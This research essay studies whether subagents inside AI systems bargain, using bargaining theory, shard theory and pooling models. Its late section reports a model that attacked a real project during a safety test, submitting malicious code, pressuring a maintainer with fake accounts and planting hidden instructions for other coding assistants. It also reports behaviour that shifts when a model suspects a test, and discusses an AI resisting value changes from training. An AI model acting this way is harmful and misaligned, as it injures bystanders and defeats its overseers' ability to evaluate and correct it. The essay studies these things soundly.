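These experiments used separate models, each with its own goal and a way to exchange messages. Subagents within one network may share the same knowledge and capacity for planning, in which case neither could outwit the other as a large model outwits a small one. A gap in skill is more plausible between a broad worldview that can plan ahead and a narrow taste that can't. Based on the experiments, the more capable subagent would likely get more in such a case, but we can't infer how much more from them. That subagent would also be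 better placed to improve its fallback by changing the agent's habits before bargaining began.

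## Whether the order of agreements changes the result

Subagents may have to settle some choices before they know what else the agent will be able to do. If the next negotiation fails, they fall back on what they have already agreed. Most bargaining rules depend on this fallback, called the disagreement point, so an early deal can influence every later one.

### An early deal becomes the next fallback

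Suppose A and B will eventually divide the agent's working time along the frontier b = 2(1 − a²), but at first the agent can do only two things. One is worth 0.8 to A and nothing to B, and the other is worth 0.5 to B and nothing to A. With lotteries, the feasible set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5). Under the Nash rule, A and B choose between the two activities by a fair coin toss, which gives A an expected 0.4 and B an expected 0.25.

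Later, the agent becomes able to divide its time freely. If A and B can't agree on a division, the coin toss stands, so the disagreement point is now (0.4, 0.25) instead of (0, 0). The Nash rule maximizes (a − 0.4)(b − 0.25) along the frontier, which gives A 0.690 and B 1.049. If the early activities had been worth 0.3 to A and 1.5 to B, the same two steps would have favoured B:

| Early options | Early deal | Final result | A's share of the time | A's weight if B's is 1 |
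|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | (0.577, 1.333) | 33% | 2.31 |
| Worth 0.8 to A or 0.5 to B | (0.4, 0.25) | (0.690, 1.049) | 48% | 2.76 |
| Worth 0.3 to A or 1.5 to B | (0.15, 0.75) | (0.509, 1.482) | 26% | 2.04 |

All three results are on the frontier, so A and B have no shared reason to reopen the bargain. The early activities are no longer useful to either of them, but still affect the merged agent's weights.

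The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same problem. It gives A 48% of the time after the early deal that favours A, 27% after the one that favours B, and 38% with no early deal. Any rule that does not depend on units, treats the parties alike and wastes nothing has to pick the midpoint of such a triangle, because changing the units makes the triangle symmetric.

The egalitarian rule gives each subagent 0.308 in the first triangle and 0.25 in the second. Both early deals lie on the line where a = b, and further bargaining from either one follows that line to (0.781, 0.781), the same result as a direct deal.

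Under the Nash rule, a subagent that expects a larger bargain later may refuse the early deal. B gets 1.333 without the coin toss and 1.049 with it, so B has a reason to veto the toss, even though it would be better off with the toss than with no deal until the larger bargain. If B vetoes the toss and the larger bargain never happens, both subagents miss the gains from the toss.

### Why only proportional rules are immune

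Kalai made this property an axiom in 1977. If the parties first bargain over any subset of the feasible set, then bargain over the full set with that deal as the disagreement point, the result must be the same as if they had bargained over the full set from the start.

For rules that treat the parties alike, a short argument shows that only the egalitarian result satisfies the axiom in the example:

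1. Let A and B first bargain over a square, the outcomes in which neither gets more than 0.781.
2. The square is symmetric, so they get equal amounts, and they have no reason to stop short of (0.781, 0.781).
3. Now let them bargain over the full set from there. Neither will accept less than it already has, and no other feasible outcome gives both of them at least 0.781.
4. By the axiom, a direct bargain over the full set must give (0.781, 0.781) too.

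If the rule may favour one party, it must still do so in a fixed ratio to satisfy the axiom. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) proves this. Suppose A and B can share one unit of utility in any proportion, and the rule gives A a third of it. Now let them share two units. By the axiom, they can settle one unit first. That leaves one more unit to share, and A gets a third of it too. B therefore gains twice as much as A, however large the total. The rest of the proof extends this ratio to feasible sets of every other shape.

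A fixed ratio is meaningless without an exchange rate between the subagents' utilities, and the agent's preferences don't determine one. Under the Nash rule, the rate depends on the available options, so new options change it. Agreements the subagents made at the old rate carry over into the new bargain.

The axiom also conflicts with claiming every available gain. Suppose A and B first bargain over a rectangle whose best corner for both is (0.577, 1.333). A rule that claims every available gain would select that corner, which would also be the final result because it is already on the frontier of the full set. But if they started with a rectangle whose best corner is (0.781, 0.781), that corner would be the final result for the same reason. The egalitarian rule avoids this contradiction by selecting (0.577, 0.577) in the first rectangle, even though B could gain another 0.756 at no loss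 to A.

Rachmilevitch's own axiom, interim improvement, concerns two parties who don't yet know whether more options will turn up. While they wait, they would like a provisional deal in case the talks collapse, but they may refuse to sign one that could change the final result. The axiom requires that there be a provisional deal that is better for both than no deal and doesn't change the final result, whether or not more options turn up. Again, only the proportional rules satisfy the axiom together with three mild conditions.

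The Nash rule fails this test. Suppose A and B don't know whether they will divide the agent's memory as well as its time. A provisional deal must give B 2.31 times as much as A to leave the result for time alone unchanged, but 1.33 times as much to leave the result for time and memory together unchanged. No deal can do both, so any provisional deal could leave one of them worse off than if they hadn't signed it. Under the egalitarian rule, any small deal with equal gains is safe for both.

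The utilitarian rule also gives the same result in any order, but only because earlier deals don't affect it. In the triangle that favours A, it picks (0.8, 0). Once the agent can divide its time, it picks (0.25, 1.875), which A would veto. If no subagent can be left below its fallback, A keeps its 0.8 and gets 64% of the time instead of 6%.

This restricted version therefore violates Kalai's axiom, but *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) shows that it satisfies a weaker one. Only the restricted utilitarian rule and the egalitarian rule satisfy both the weaker axiom and several standard conditions. Both rules still depend on an exchange rate between the subagents' utilities.

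### Bargaining in many small steps

An agent that keeps learning may give its subagents a long series of bargains instead of two. O'Neill and colleagues model this as an agenda, a feasible set that grows continuously, where the deal at each moment is the fallback for the next. Their condition is weaker than Kalai's. If the parties stop at an interim deal and restart from there, the same agenda must lead to the same later deals, but a different agenda may lead to different ones.

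When the steps are tiny, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules produce the same path. Each step adds only a thin strip to the feasible set, and the frontier of that strip is nearly straight. The two rules select the same point on a straight frontier. At each moment, the ratio of B's gain to A's equals the rate at which B's utility falls as A's rises along the frontier.

The agenda itself still matters. Suppose A and B settle the agent's working time one minute at a time. The frontier's rate of exchange is 4a throughout, so b grows as 2a². When they have allocated all the time, each has half of it, which is worth 0.707 to A and 1 to B. A's diminishing returns no longer reduce its share, because they are negligible within a single minute.

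Now suppose A and B bargain over all the time from the start, but there is only a small chance that the agent will carry out any division they agree on. The chance rises in small steps to certainty, and A and B bargain at each step. This path leads to the ordinary Nash result, which gives A a third of the time. So A prefers to negotiate minute by minute, while B prefers to negotiate over all the time at once.

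O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given, though they cite a few models in which the parties also negotiate over which issues come first. The bargaining procedure may also determine whether the subagents use a rule whose result doesn't depend on earlier agreements. *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints* (Hu and Rocheteau, 2020) extends Rubinstein's alternating-offers game into one that can lead to either the Nash rule or one of Kalai's proportional rules.

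### Wealth as a record of past trades

When subagents trade with each other, history matters even if they renegotiate nothing, because every trade changes what they own. The pepper and mushroom market in Soares's dialogue with Wentworth illustrates this. Alice cares twice as much about peppers as about mushrooms, Bob has the opposite tastes, and both have logarithmic utility functions. When a mushroom trades for three peppers, Alice holds six peppers for every mushroom and Bob holds one and a half.

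Suppose one of them owns nearly everything, and an outsider offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms:

| Who is rich | Peppers owned | Mushrooms owned | Peppers needed to make up for 10,000 mushrooms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 | 20,000 | About 49,700 | Accepts |
| Bob | 30,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 | Refuses |

(The dialogue has an offer of 25,000 peppers, but a slip in a derivative swaps the two traders' holdings. With the slip corrected, both would refuse that offer.)

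The internal price is the same in both cases, so someone who saw only prices couldn't predict the market's response. With these utility functions, trade maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, with weights proportional to their wealth. Shifting wealth between them therefore changes the goal the market appears to pursue.

For instance, Alice keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers and the rest in mushrooms, while Bob keeps one third in peppers and the rest in mushrooms. If peppers double in price relative to mushrooms, Alice's wealth, measured in mushrooms, grows by two thirds and Bob's by one third, so her weight rises by a quarter relative to his. They could prevent this by insuring each other beforehand. If they agree on how likely each price change is, an efficient contract keeps their weights constant however prices change. Soares's prediction that clever subagents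 merge amounts to a prediction that they will sign such contracts. Without the contracts, subagents in a market still have weights, but chance changes in prices can shift them.

### Bets on what will happen

Insurance keeps the weights constant only if the subagents agree about probabilities. If they disagree, they want to bet, and the weights then have to move. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out how far. Two parties with different beliefs and different utility functions build a machine to act for them both. Its policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it always maximizes

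w_A × P_A × E_A[u_A] + w_B × P_B × E_B[u_B].

Here w_A is A's starting weight, P_A is the probability A assigned in advance to everything the machine has observed so far, and E_A[u_A] is A's expected utility under A's own beliefs. The terms for B are defined the same way. So each observation multiplies a party's weight by the probability that party assigned to it.

Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each. A gives some event a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. If the event happens, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to weights of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B so that they sum to 1. If it doesn't happen, A's weight falls to 0.125 and B's rises to 0.875. When the agent then divides its working time, A gets 56% of it in the first case and about 0.1% in the second.

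Both parties accept such swings because, as with the bet on rain, each expects to win. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure a robot's camera will show a cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure the tint will be green. Each expects a utility of 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, and only 20 if it always splits the cake.

The weights only multiply, so the order of events doesn't affect them if each subagent regards the events as independent. A correct prediction followed by a bad miss leaves A with the same weight as the reverse order. Multiplication also means that a subagent that gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight permanently.

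If the subagents share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Subagents in one system may often share beliefs, since they can learn from the same observations. Critch's result applies to disagreements that persist even when each party knows what the other believes. It also leaves open how to stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs.

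A shift in weights could look to the agent like a change of mind about values. Critch points out that the formula has the same form as updating on evidence about which party's values are correct, although the model contains no such fact. A person who weighed several outlooks this way might feel that they had answered a moral question, when one of their outlooks had only predicted events better than the others.

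### Influence that arrives early

In Critch's model, a subagent must continue to predict well to keep its weight, but Ngo expects some subagents to keep theirs merely because they were there first. In *Coalitional agency*, he compares them to his own childhood goals, which still influence what he does.

Ngo finds some support for this in decision theory. Garrabrant has argued that an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself becomes updateless, so it keeps to policies it would have chosen earlier. Ngo takes this to mean roughly that an agent should respect its past selves. It is uncertain whether subagents can rely on one another to do so. If they can, how much early influence matters depends on what the early subagent secured.

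Suppose A secured a guaranteed utility of 0.4 before B had any influence, and B's fallback is 0. Under the Nash rule, A gets 53% of the agent's time, compared with 33% without the guarantee. If the agent then becomes so capable that every division of its time is worth ten times as much to both subagents, but A's guarantee stays at 0.4, A's share falls to 35%.

A claim to a share of influence doesn't shrink this way. If A secured three times as much bargaining power as B, it gets 60% of the time no matter how capable the agent becomes.

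This is in tension with Ngo's point that old commitments take up only a small share of a smarter agent's resources. That is plausible for commitments of a fixed amount, but fixed amounts hardly affect what a much more capable agent pursues. Early influence changes the final goal a lot only if it is a claim to a percentage of the agent's resources, and that percentage doesn't shrink as the agent's resources grow.

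### Who signs first

With three or more subagents, two can merge before the others join. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models players who sign binding agreements, combine existing groups under larger ones, and sometimes cancel agreements. A grand coalition is an agreement that covers everyone. The signers of each agreement divide the surplus it creates, measured against the situation in which only that agreement is missing.

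One of Heitzig's examples has three identical players who can each make an effort that benefits all of them. The final agreement always produces a total of 13.5, but the division depends on who signed first:

| Order of signing | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A and B, then C joins | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| B and C, then A joins | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

When A and B sign first, they work harder, and C benefits without doing any more. A and B then get 3 each, and C gets 4.5. Bringing C in raises the total by 3, which the three players split equally, so C still ends up with 1.5 more than each of the others. Each player would therefore prefer the other two to sign first.

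This could delay a merger, but under some conditions it cannot prevent one. Heitzig proves that a grand coalition, which includes every player, lasts once formed, and that no smaller arrangement is permanent. The players therefore either end up in one coalition or go on forming and cancelling agreements forever. Three players reach the grand coalition if a technical condition on ties is met. Larger groups reach it if the players are impatient enough, or if each player prefers every possible grand coalition to every smaller arrangement.

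For four or more patient players, nobody knows whether endless cycling is possible. Heitzig has ruled out cycles that follow a fixed schedule, which leaves only random ones. In simulations of two economic models with four players, every equilibrium he found ended in a grand coalition. In one of the models, the least efficient of four firms would get 4.31 from a cartel that all four signed at once and 4.97 if it joined after the other three. This gave it a reason to hold out, but the full cartel still formed within two steps.

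How the players share the surplus affects whether they are guaranteed to form a grand coalition. Under myopic sharing, they divide the gain in current payoffs. Patience then makes a grand coalition harder to guarantee, because patient players lose little by waiting for better terms. Under far-sighted sharing, they divide the gain in long-term payoffs, including the effects of later agreements. If every agreement also leaves its signatories jointly no worse off in the long run, nobody gains by cancelling one. A group of n players then reaches the grand coalition in at most n − 1 moves, however patient they are.

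Fast negotiation has the same effect as patience. Heitzig makes this point about automated negotiators, which finish a round of talks in seconds instead of years. Subagents inside one system might negotiate even faster, which would put them in the case where myopic sharing guarantees least.

Two of the model's assumptions make unification easier. The first is that players can make side payments of any size. Without these payments, a merger could leave someone worse off, and the players could settle permanently into separate blocs. The second is that a coalition acts as a single player as soon as its members sign, so the model can't explain how two subagents come to act as one. The model does suggest that the order of signing affects who gets what more than it affects whether everyone joins.

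### When history drops out

Subagents can most reliably remove the influence of history by striking one bargain at the start that covers every choice and every event. Their weights then stay fixed if they have the same beliefs, and otherwise change only through bets that both wanted to make. A proportional rule also makes the order of deals irrelevant, without requiring the subagents to plan for everything in advance, as long as they keep the same exchange rate throughout. They could also cancel all earlier deals whenever new options appear and bargain again from the original disagreement point, but then an early deal wouldn't protect either of them.

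When subagents can make side payments in something they all value equally, the group maximizes the same total in whatever order its members join. Its choices therefore don't depend on history, as in Heitzig's example, and the order affects only the payments between members.

When history affects the result, it can do so through luck or through starting strength. Suppose A and B don't know which early activities the agent will have, and the set that favours A is as likely as the set that favours B. Both do slightly better if they agree on how to divide the time before they find out, as with the two habits that might have determined their fallback. Subagents that can plan ahead therefore have a reason to remove this kind of luck.

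The subagents have no such shared reason to remove an advantage that A is sure to have. If A knows that the early activities will favour it, agreeing to ignore them would only reduce its share. Better foresight and more reliable contracts can therefore make a merged agent's goal depend less on chance, but it would still depend just as much on which subagent started out stronger.

The difference also affects how well anyone could predict the goal. If starting strength determines it, an observer who could measure each subagent's fallback and influence could in principle work out the goal. If it depends on which options happened to come first, on how a bet turned out, or on an arbitrary choice that closed a preferential gap, the observer could only estimate probabilities from the same measurements. Two training runs that began with the same subagents at the same strengths could then produce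 AIs with different goals.

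## Whether the parts of real AI systems bargain at all

A part of an AI system can bargain only if it has aims of its own, some grasp of how a deal would affect them, and the power to hold things up by refusing. Economists represent incomplete preferences with committees of utility functions, which don't have to meet any of these conditions. Such a committee can be read descriptively, as a summary of how the agent chooses, or mechanistically, as a claim that parts of the agent actually reach the decision together. If the committee exists only in the description, it may help us predict the agent's current choices, but there are no parties who could make a deal that changes its later ones.

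### Enough subagents can fit almost anything

Vetoes at least rule something out, since a committee whose members can all veto a change never goes round in a cycle. Other ways of combining subagents rule out much less. Suppose each of three subagents scores the pizzas on the menu from 0 for its least favourite to 1 for its favourite, and the agent takes the pizza with the highest total:

| | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
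|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent One | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Subagent Two | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Subagent Three | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2 | 0.5 |

If mushroom isn't on the menu, the scores are rescaled so that each subagent gives 1 to the pizza it prefers and 0 to the other. Anchovy then beats pepperoni 2 to 1. So an agent made of these three subagents chooses anchovy when those are the only two options, but pepperoni when mushroom is also available. No single utility function produces this pattern.

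Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves combine their preferences typically can't name any choices that would refute the model, unless something limits the number of selves. In an earlier working paper, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) counted the "mistakes" by which an agent's choices depart from those of a single utility maximizer. Under one further assumption, five selves per mistake are generically enough to account for the agent's choices. A model with no more than five hundred selves could then perfectly fit the choices of an AI that made a hundred such mistakes, but the fit would not be evidence that the AI contained more than one self.

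### Goals that change without a deal

Wentworth and Lorell's argument relies on contracts that both parties accept, whereas gradient descent can change the parts of a network without any agreement between them. If John and David were parts of a network and training rewarded choosing pepperoni over anchovy, gradient descent would strengthen whatever produced that choice, whether or not David got anything in return.

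Training might also replace several goals with one that none of the subagents held. Ngo calls this value systematization, and in his account of coalitional agency he treats the drive behind it as one more party to the bargaining. His earlier essay *Value systematization* (2023) describes it without bargaining, as a balance between simplicity and conservatism, both of which can come from the training procedure. Conservatism can arise because gradient descent changes a network in small steps and the early layers can be harder to change than the later ones, so goals encoded there may survive. Simplicity can arise because trained networks tend towards simple solutions, and developers often add penalties that strengthen this tendency. The nearest thing to an existing example is "grokking", in which a network seems to have stopped learning from its training data but, after much more training, suddenly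 does far better on new cases.

In one of Ngo's examples, an AI values curiosity, access to tools and a stockpile of resources, and comes to see all three as instances of gaining power over the world. If the three values had merged by bargaining, each would have a weight in the new utility function, so the AI would never choose an outcome that was worse by all three. An AI that values power itself might well accept less of all three in return for more power. Simplification can therefore leave every original goal less satisfied, the one result that bargainers with vetoes would be sure to prevent.

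Training can also narrow a goal. Suppose an AI has learned to value resources in general, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns just as much reward as valuing resources, so if valuing money is simpler, the broader goal may disappear. Ngo also considers an AI with many values, all but one of which have merged into a single principle. The remaining value now accounts for a disproportionate share of the complexity, so training may discard it, whereas a subagent with that value could hold out for better terms in a negotiation.

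One commenter on the essay saw no reason why a mind that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that summarizes them. The commenter thought it could instead use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts. For instance, someone may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, wrong to push a person onto the tracks, and morally irrelevant whether one acts with a lever or by hand. Ngo expects capable minds to notice when their thinking doesn't make sense and fix it.

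The same commenter suggested that an agent might delete a value that the others always outvote, because keeping it takes computation and never changes a choice. This would be harmless if the agent's options stayed the same. But a subagent with any foresight would object, since its vote might decide a choice among new options. Checking whether such values survive in real systems would give some evidence about whether any part of the system defends them.

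Ngo describes the idea as very speculative. He expects AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because artificial networks are less limited by space and data than brains are. If he is right about that, more of an AI's original goals will remain to conflict with each other, but it doesn't follow that they will negotiate.

### Shard theory

According to shard theory, the parts of real AI systems might bargain. Its proponents think that training gives a network many separate values, called shards, each of which influences decisions in the kinds of situation where it led to reward. Filan (2023) interviewed Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, and asked whether superhuman AI would look like a ruthless utility maximizer or more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

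Alex Turner, another of its main proponents, gave the best-known example in 2022. In it, developers want an AI that cares about diamonds. They start with a network that has learned to perceive, predict and act by imitation, then set it increasingly hard tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and finding its way through real mazes. After each success, the AI ends up near a diamond and receives a reward. Turner expects a diamond shard to form, along with other shards the developers didn't intend.

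Bargaining happens in the later stages. Once the AI can predict how further training would change it, it avoids plans that would weaken its interest in diamonds, because those plans lead to fewer diamonds. Its shards then settle on a utility function they can all accept, which Turner calls a values handshake. If another shard wants staples, it and the diamond shard might divide up the comets, each taking those better suited to its product. A shard that directly opposes stronger ones may lose everything. Turner's example is hostility to outsiders in a mind where kindness has more influence over reflection.

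Soares doubts almost every step. Training an AI to think well also rewards goals such as understanding the world or saving memory, which have little to do with diamonds. The supposed diamond shard may care about glitter, stones cut in a particular style, or being close to diamonds. The result of reflection also depends heavily on how the agent resolves its conflicts. For example, many people who couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another could still drop a nuclear bomb. They might conclude that they should care more about distant people, or less about those in front of them. Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would reject any settlement that didn't lead to real diamonds, though he agreed that an AI that wanted only diamonds would be very hard to produce.

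Two other objections are more damaging to the idea that shards bargain. One commenter expected the shards most closely tied to planning to do the reflecting. They would treat the other shards as part of the situation, much as a person plans around a craving for ice cream without consulting it, so the other shards would have no part in the bargaining. Another commenter objected that the theory explains little about how shards that amount to simple rules, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", turn into shards that negotiate like rational agents. Turner agreed that this gap is substantial. Ngo's coalitional agency has the same gap, because it assumes that subagents understand their own situation.

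### The same sums without traders

Some learning rules do the same calculations as markets, which is another reason to take internal bargaining seriously. Suppose A and B each own half the money in a prediction market. A thinks an event has a probability of 0.9 and B thinks 0.3, and each spends that fraction of its money on "yes" shares and the rest on "no" shares. The price of a "yes" share that pays 1 settles at 0.6. If the event happens, A's money grows by half and B's falls by half, so A then has 75% of the total and B has 25%.

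Critch's formula gave these same weights in the same case. Bayes' rule also gives them to a single reasoner who starts with even odds between two hypotheses and then sees the event. Bayes' rule involves no bargaining, since its hypotheses own nothing and can't refuse a trade. So if a network contains something that looks like a market, with influence going to whatever predicted well, it may be only a learning rule.

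### Subagents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) is the most developed attempt to apply the idea to neural networks. Lee and colleagues represent each subagent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. A subagent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so the more probable the outcome, the more the subagent counts as favouring it. They chose the logarithm because training a language model maximizes the log-probability of real text.

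To combine the subagents, we multiply their probabilities, with each raised to the power of its weight, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z.

Here the weights β sum to 1 and Z is the rescaling factor. This is called logarithmic pooling. On the logarithmic scale it is a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The alternative, linear pooling, takes a weighted average of the probabilities themselves.

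Each subagent's welfare gap measures what it gains by joining the pool:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the subagent's expected utility when the pool determines the outcome, and the second is its expected utility when it has sole control. If no subagent's gap is negative, the subagents form what Lee and colleagues call a unanimously compositional group.

John and David can form one. Suppose only three pizzas are available, and the two have equal weights:

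| Who decides | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John alone | 79% | 20% | 1% | −0.554 |
| David alone | 79% | 1% | 20% | −1.123 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.528 |
| Linear pool | 79% | 10.5% | 10.5% | −0.839 |

Under logarithmic pooling, John does slightly better than if he decided alone, and so does David, because the numbers are symmetrical. Each nearly rules out the other's second choice, and because pooling multiplies their probabilities, a low probability from either one works like a soft veto. Most of the probability removed this way goes to sausage, which both like best.

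With only two outcomes, the subagents can't both gain. Suppose John gives sausage 90% and cheese 10%, and David gives them 60% and 40%. The pool gives sausage about 79%, which is better for David but worse for John. The pooled probability always lies between the two original ones, so both subagents lose if they favour different outcomes, and if they favour the same one, whoever favoured it more strongly loses.

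Linear pooling fails however many outcomes there are. It gives the same probabilities as a lottery over who decides, and in the example John's expected utility falls to −0.839 because David might win. We can prove this in general by rewriting the welfare gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. A weighted average of distributions is at least as spread out as its members are on average, so the weighted sum of the gaps can't be above zero. If one subagent gains, another therefore loses.

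With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but it doesn't always. Lee and colleagues prove that some groups of subagents can't all gain under any weights. John and David can't both gain, at least with equal weights, if they stop agreeing on a favourite. Suppose John gives pepperoni 60%, sausage 39% and anchovy 1%, and David has the same numbers with pepperoni and anchovy swapped. The pool still favours sausage, at 72%, but John's expected utility falls from −0.72 to −1.40.

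This would count against bargaining between A and B, whose conflicts were mostly about different favourites, if each could otherwise have sole control. The welfare gap compares the pool with sole control, but two subagents in one system can't both have that. If their real alternative is a coin toss over who decides, John can expect only −1.93 without a deal, and the pool is clearly better for both. The impossibility results therefore depend on an unusually generous disagreement point. They show when subagents would want to join a group if they could otherwise act alone, so they apply better to separate agents than to parts of one network.

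### What the theorems leave open

In one sense, logarithmic pooling happens inside real networks. Most language models end by adding up scores for each possible next word and converting the totals into probabilities. If we split the scores into several parts, adding them is the same as pooling the distributions that the parts represent. But we can split a sum in any number of ways. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities is the logarithmic pool of any number of subagents, from two up, all different from one another. Ambrus and Rozen found the same problem with choices, and it arises here even though the rule for combining subagents is fixed.

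A subagent can benefit from joining a group even if one of its own parts loses. But when every member of a group gains, any small enough change to the overall distribution still leaves some way to split it so that every member gains.

Lee and colleagues apply this to the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. After developers train a model to be helpful, for example, users may find it easier to make the model play a hostile character. The theory treats the helpful character, Luigi, and the hostile one, Waluigi, as subagents. Suppose training raises Luigi's weight while the model's overall distribution stays within a small distance of the original, and no other subagent that shifts the distribution in Luigi's direction loses weight. If the increase is large enough compared with that distance, Waluigi's weight must also rise to offset Luigi's greater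 effect on the distribution.

The mathematics is sound, but most of the result comes from the assumption that the model's behaviour barely changes. Waluigi gains weight only to offset Luigi's gain, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model as a whole becomes more hostile. Training could also avoid the effect by taking weight from other friendly subagents. A further theorem shows that deliberately bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, given the same limit on how far the model may move from the original. It doesn't show that this would work on a trained model, because the proof covers only small changes and treats Waluigi as a direction that developers can find and push against.

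Lee and colleagues call the characters heuristic names for parts of a probability model and say that these parts don't have to match any circuit or recognizable persona in a network. They also assume that predicting an outcome means favouring it, but a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. Their framework covers only one step of the model's output at a time, so it leaves out deals in which one subagent gives way now and gets its turn later, which were the main source of gains for A and B.

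### A model that condemns the attack it carries out

Current AI systems behave as though they had conflicting aims. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

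On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no harm, or asked it directly about the attack.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on how the question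 is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

Stronger evidence of harm did not lower the attack rate, but an explicit instruction did. This counts against the idea that two subagents were bargaining over what to do, one that wants to finish the task and one that wants to avoid harm. If they were, stronger evidence of harm would have given the second subagent more to lose, and we would expect fewer attacks, or at least a less harmful way of reaching the same goal.

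A coalition model fits better if each subagent makes one type of decision alone, with a harm-avoidance subagent controlling answers and a task-completion subagent controlling actions. But the same data fit an account with no subagents. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. The model would then have learned different habits for different situations, which would look the same as subagents dividing up decisions by agreement.

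The researchers also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Anthropic's own account of similar incidents described biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task. A single strong drive to finish the task would explain both the bias and the recklessness.

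The models' written reasoning sometimes reads like an argument between two people, but one person thinking through a problem also raises objections and answers them. Mythos 5 wrote that a real user was active in a discussion on a public site and that it should be careful, then wrote that the scene was presumably staged. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, listed evidence for and against the test's designers having intended the attack. More tellingly, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks came with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. If some part of the model objected to the other attacks, the objection didn't appear in the text. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that affects a model's choice, so this doesn't rule out a hidden negotiation, but it gives us little reason to believe in one.

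In a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of trials, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. The later models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, and suspecting a test generally led models not to attack. The improvement might therefore come from better values or from better recognition of tests. Shard theory would predict the second explanation, since it expects the situation to determine which values are active. But a shard that takes over when the model suspects a test, and has no influence otherwise, isn't bargaining with other shards.

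### A test for bargaining

To tell bargaining from mere inconsistency, we need choices that bargainers would make and a badly organized agent wouldn't. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) offers a candidate, starting from two well-known patterns in human choices. Suppose people are split between two flats, one closer to work and the other near better schools. In the compromise effect, a third flat appears that is even closer to work and has even worse schools, and most people choose the one that is now in the middle. In the attraction effect, the third flat is instead worse in both respects than one of the originals but not the other, and most people choose the original that beats it.

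De Clippel and Eliaz explain both as a bargain between two selves who each care about one respect. The selves use the same rule that chose plan Q for A and B, which is based only on rankings. Each self gives an option one point for every available option it ranks below that one, and the agent picks the option whose lower score is highest. Economists call this fallback bargaining because it gives the same result as letting both selves fall back from their first choices to their second, third and so on until they find an option both can accept.

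Suppose an AI has one subagent that cares about speed and another that cares about safety, and it can carry out a task in several ways. Each cell gives the speed subagent's score, then the safety subagent's:

| Available routes | Fast | Middle | Third route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | None | Either |
| With a slower, safer route | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | Middle |
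| With a slightly worse version of the middle route | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | Middle |

The second row shows the compromise effect and the third shows the attraction effect. An agent that added up the two scores would also choose the middle route in the third row, but in the second row every route would total 2, so it would have no preference. The compromise effect is therefore the better sign of bargaining. An agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of utilities shows neither effect, because its preference between the fast and middle routes doesn't depend on what else is available.

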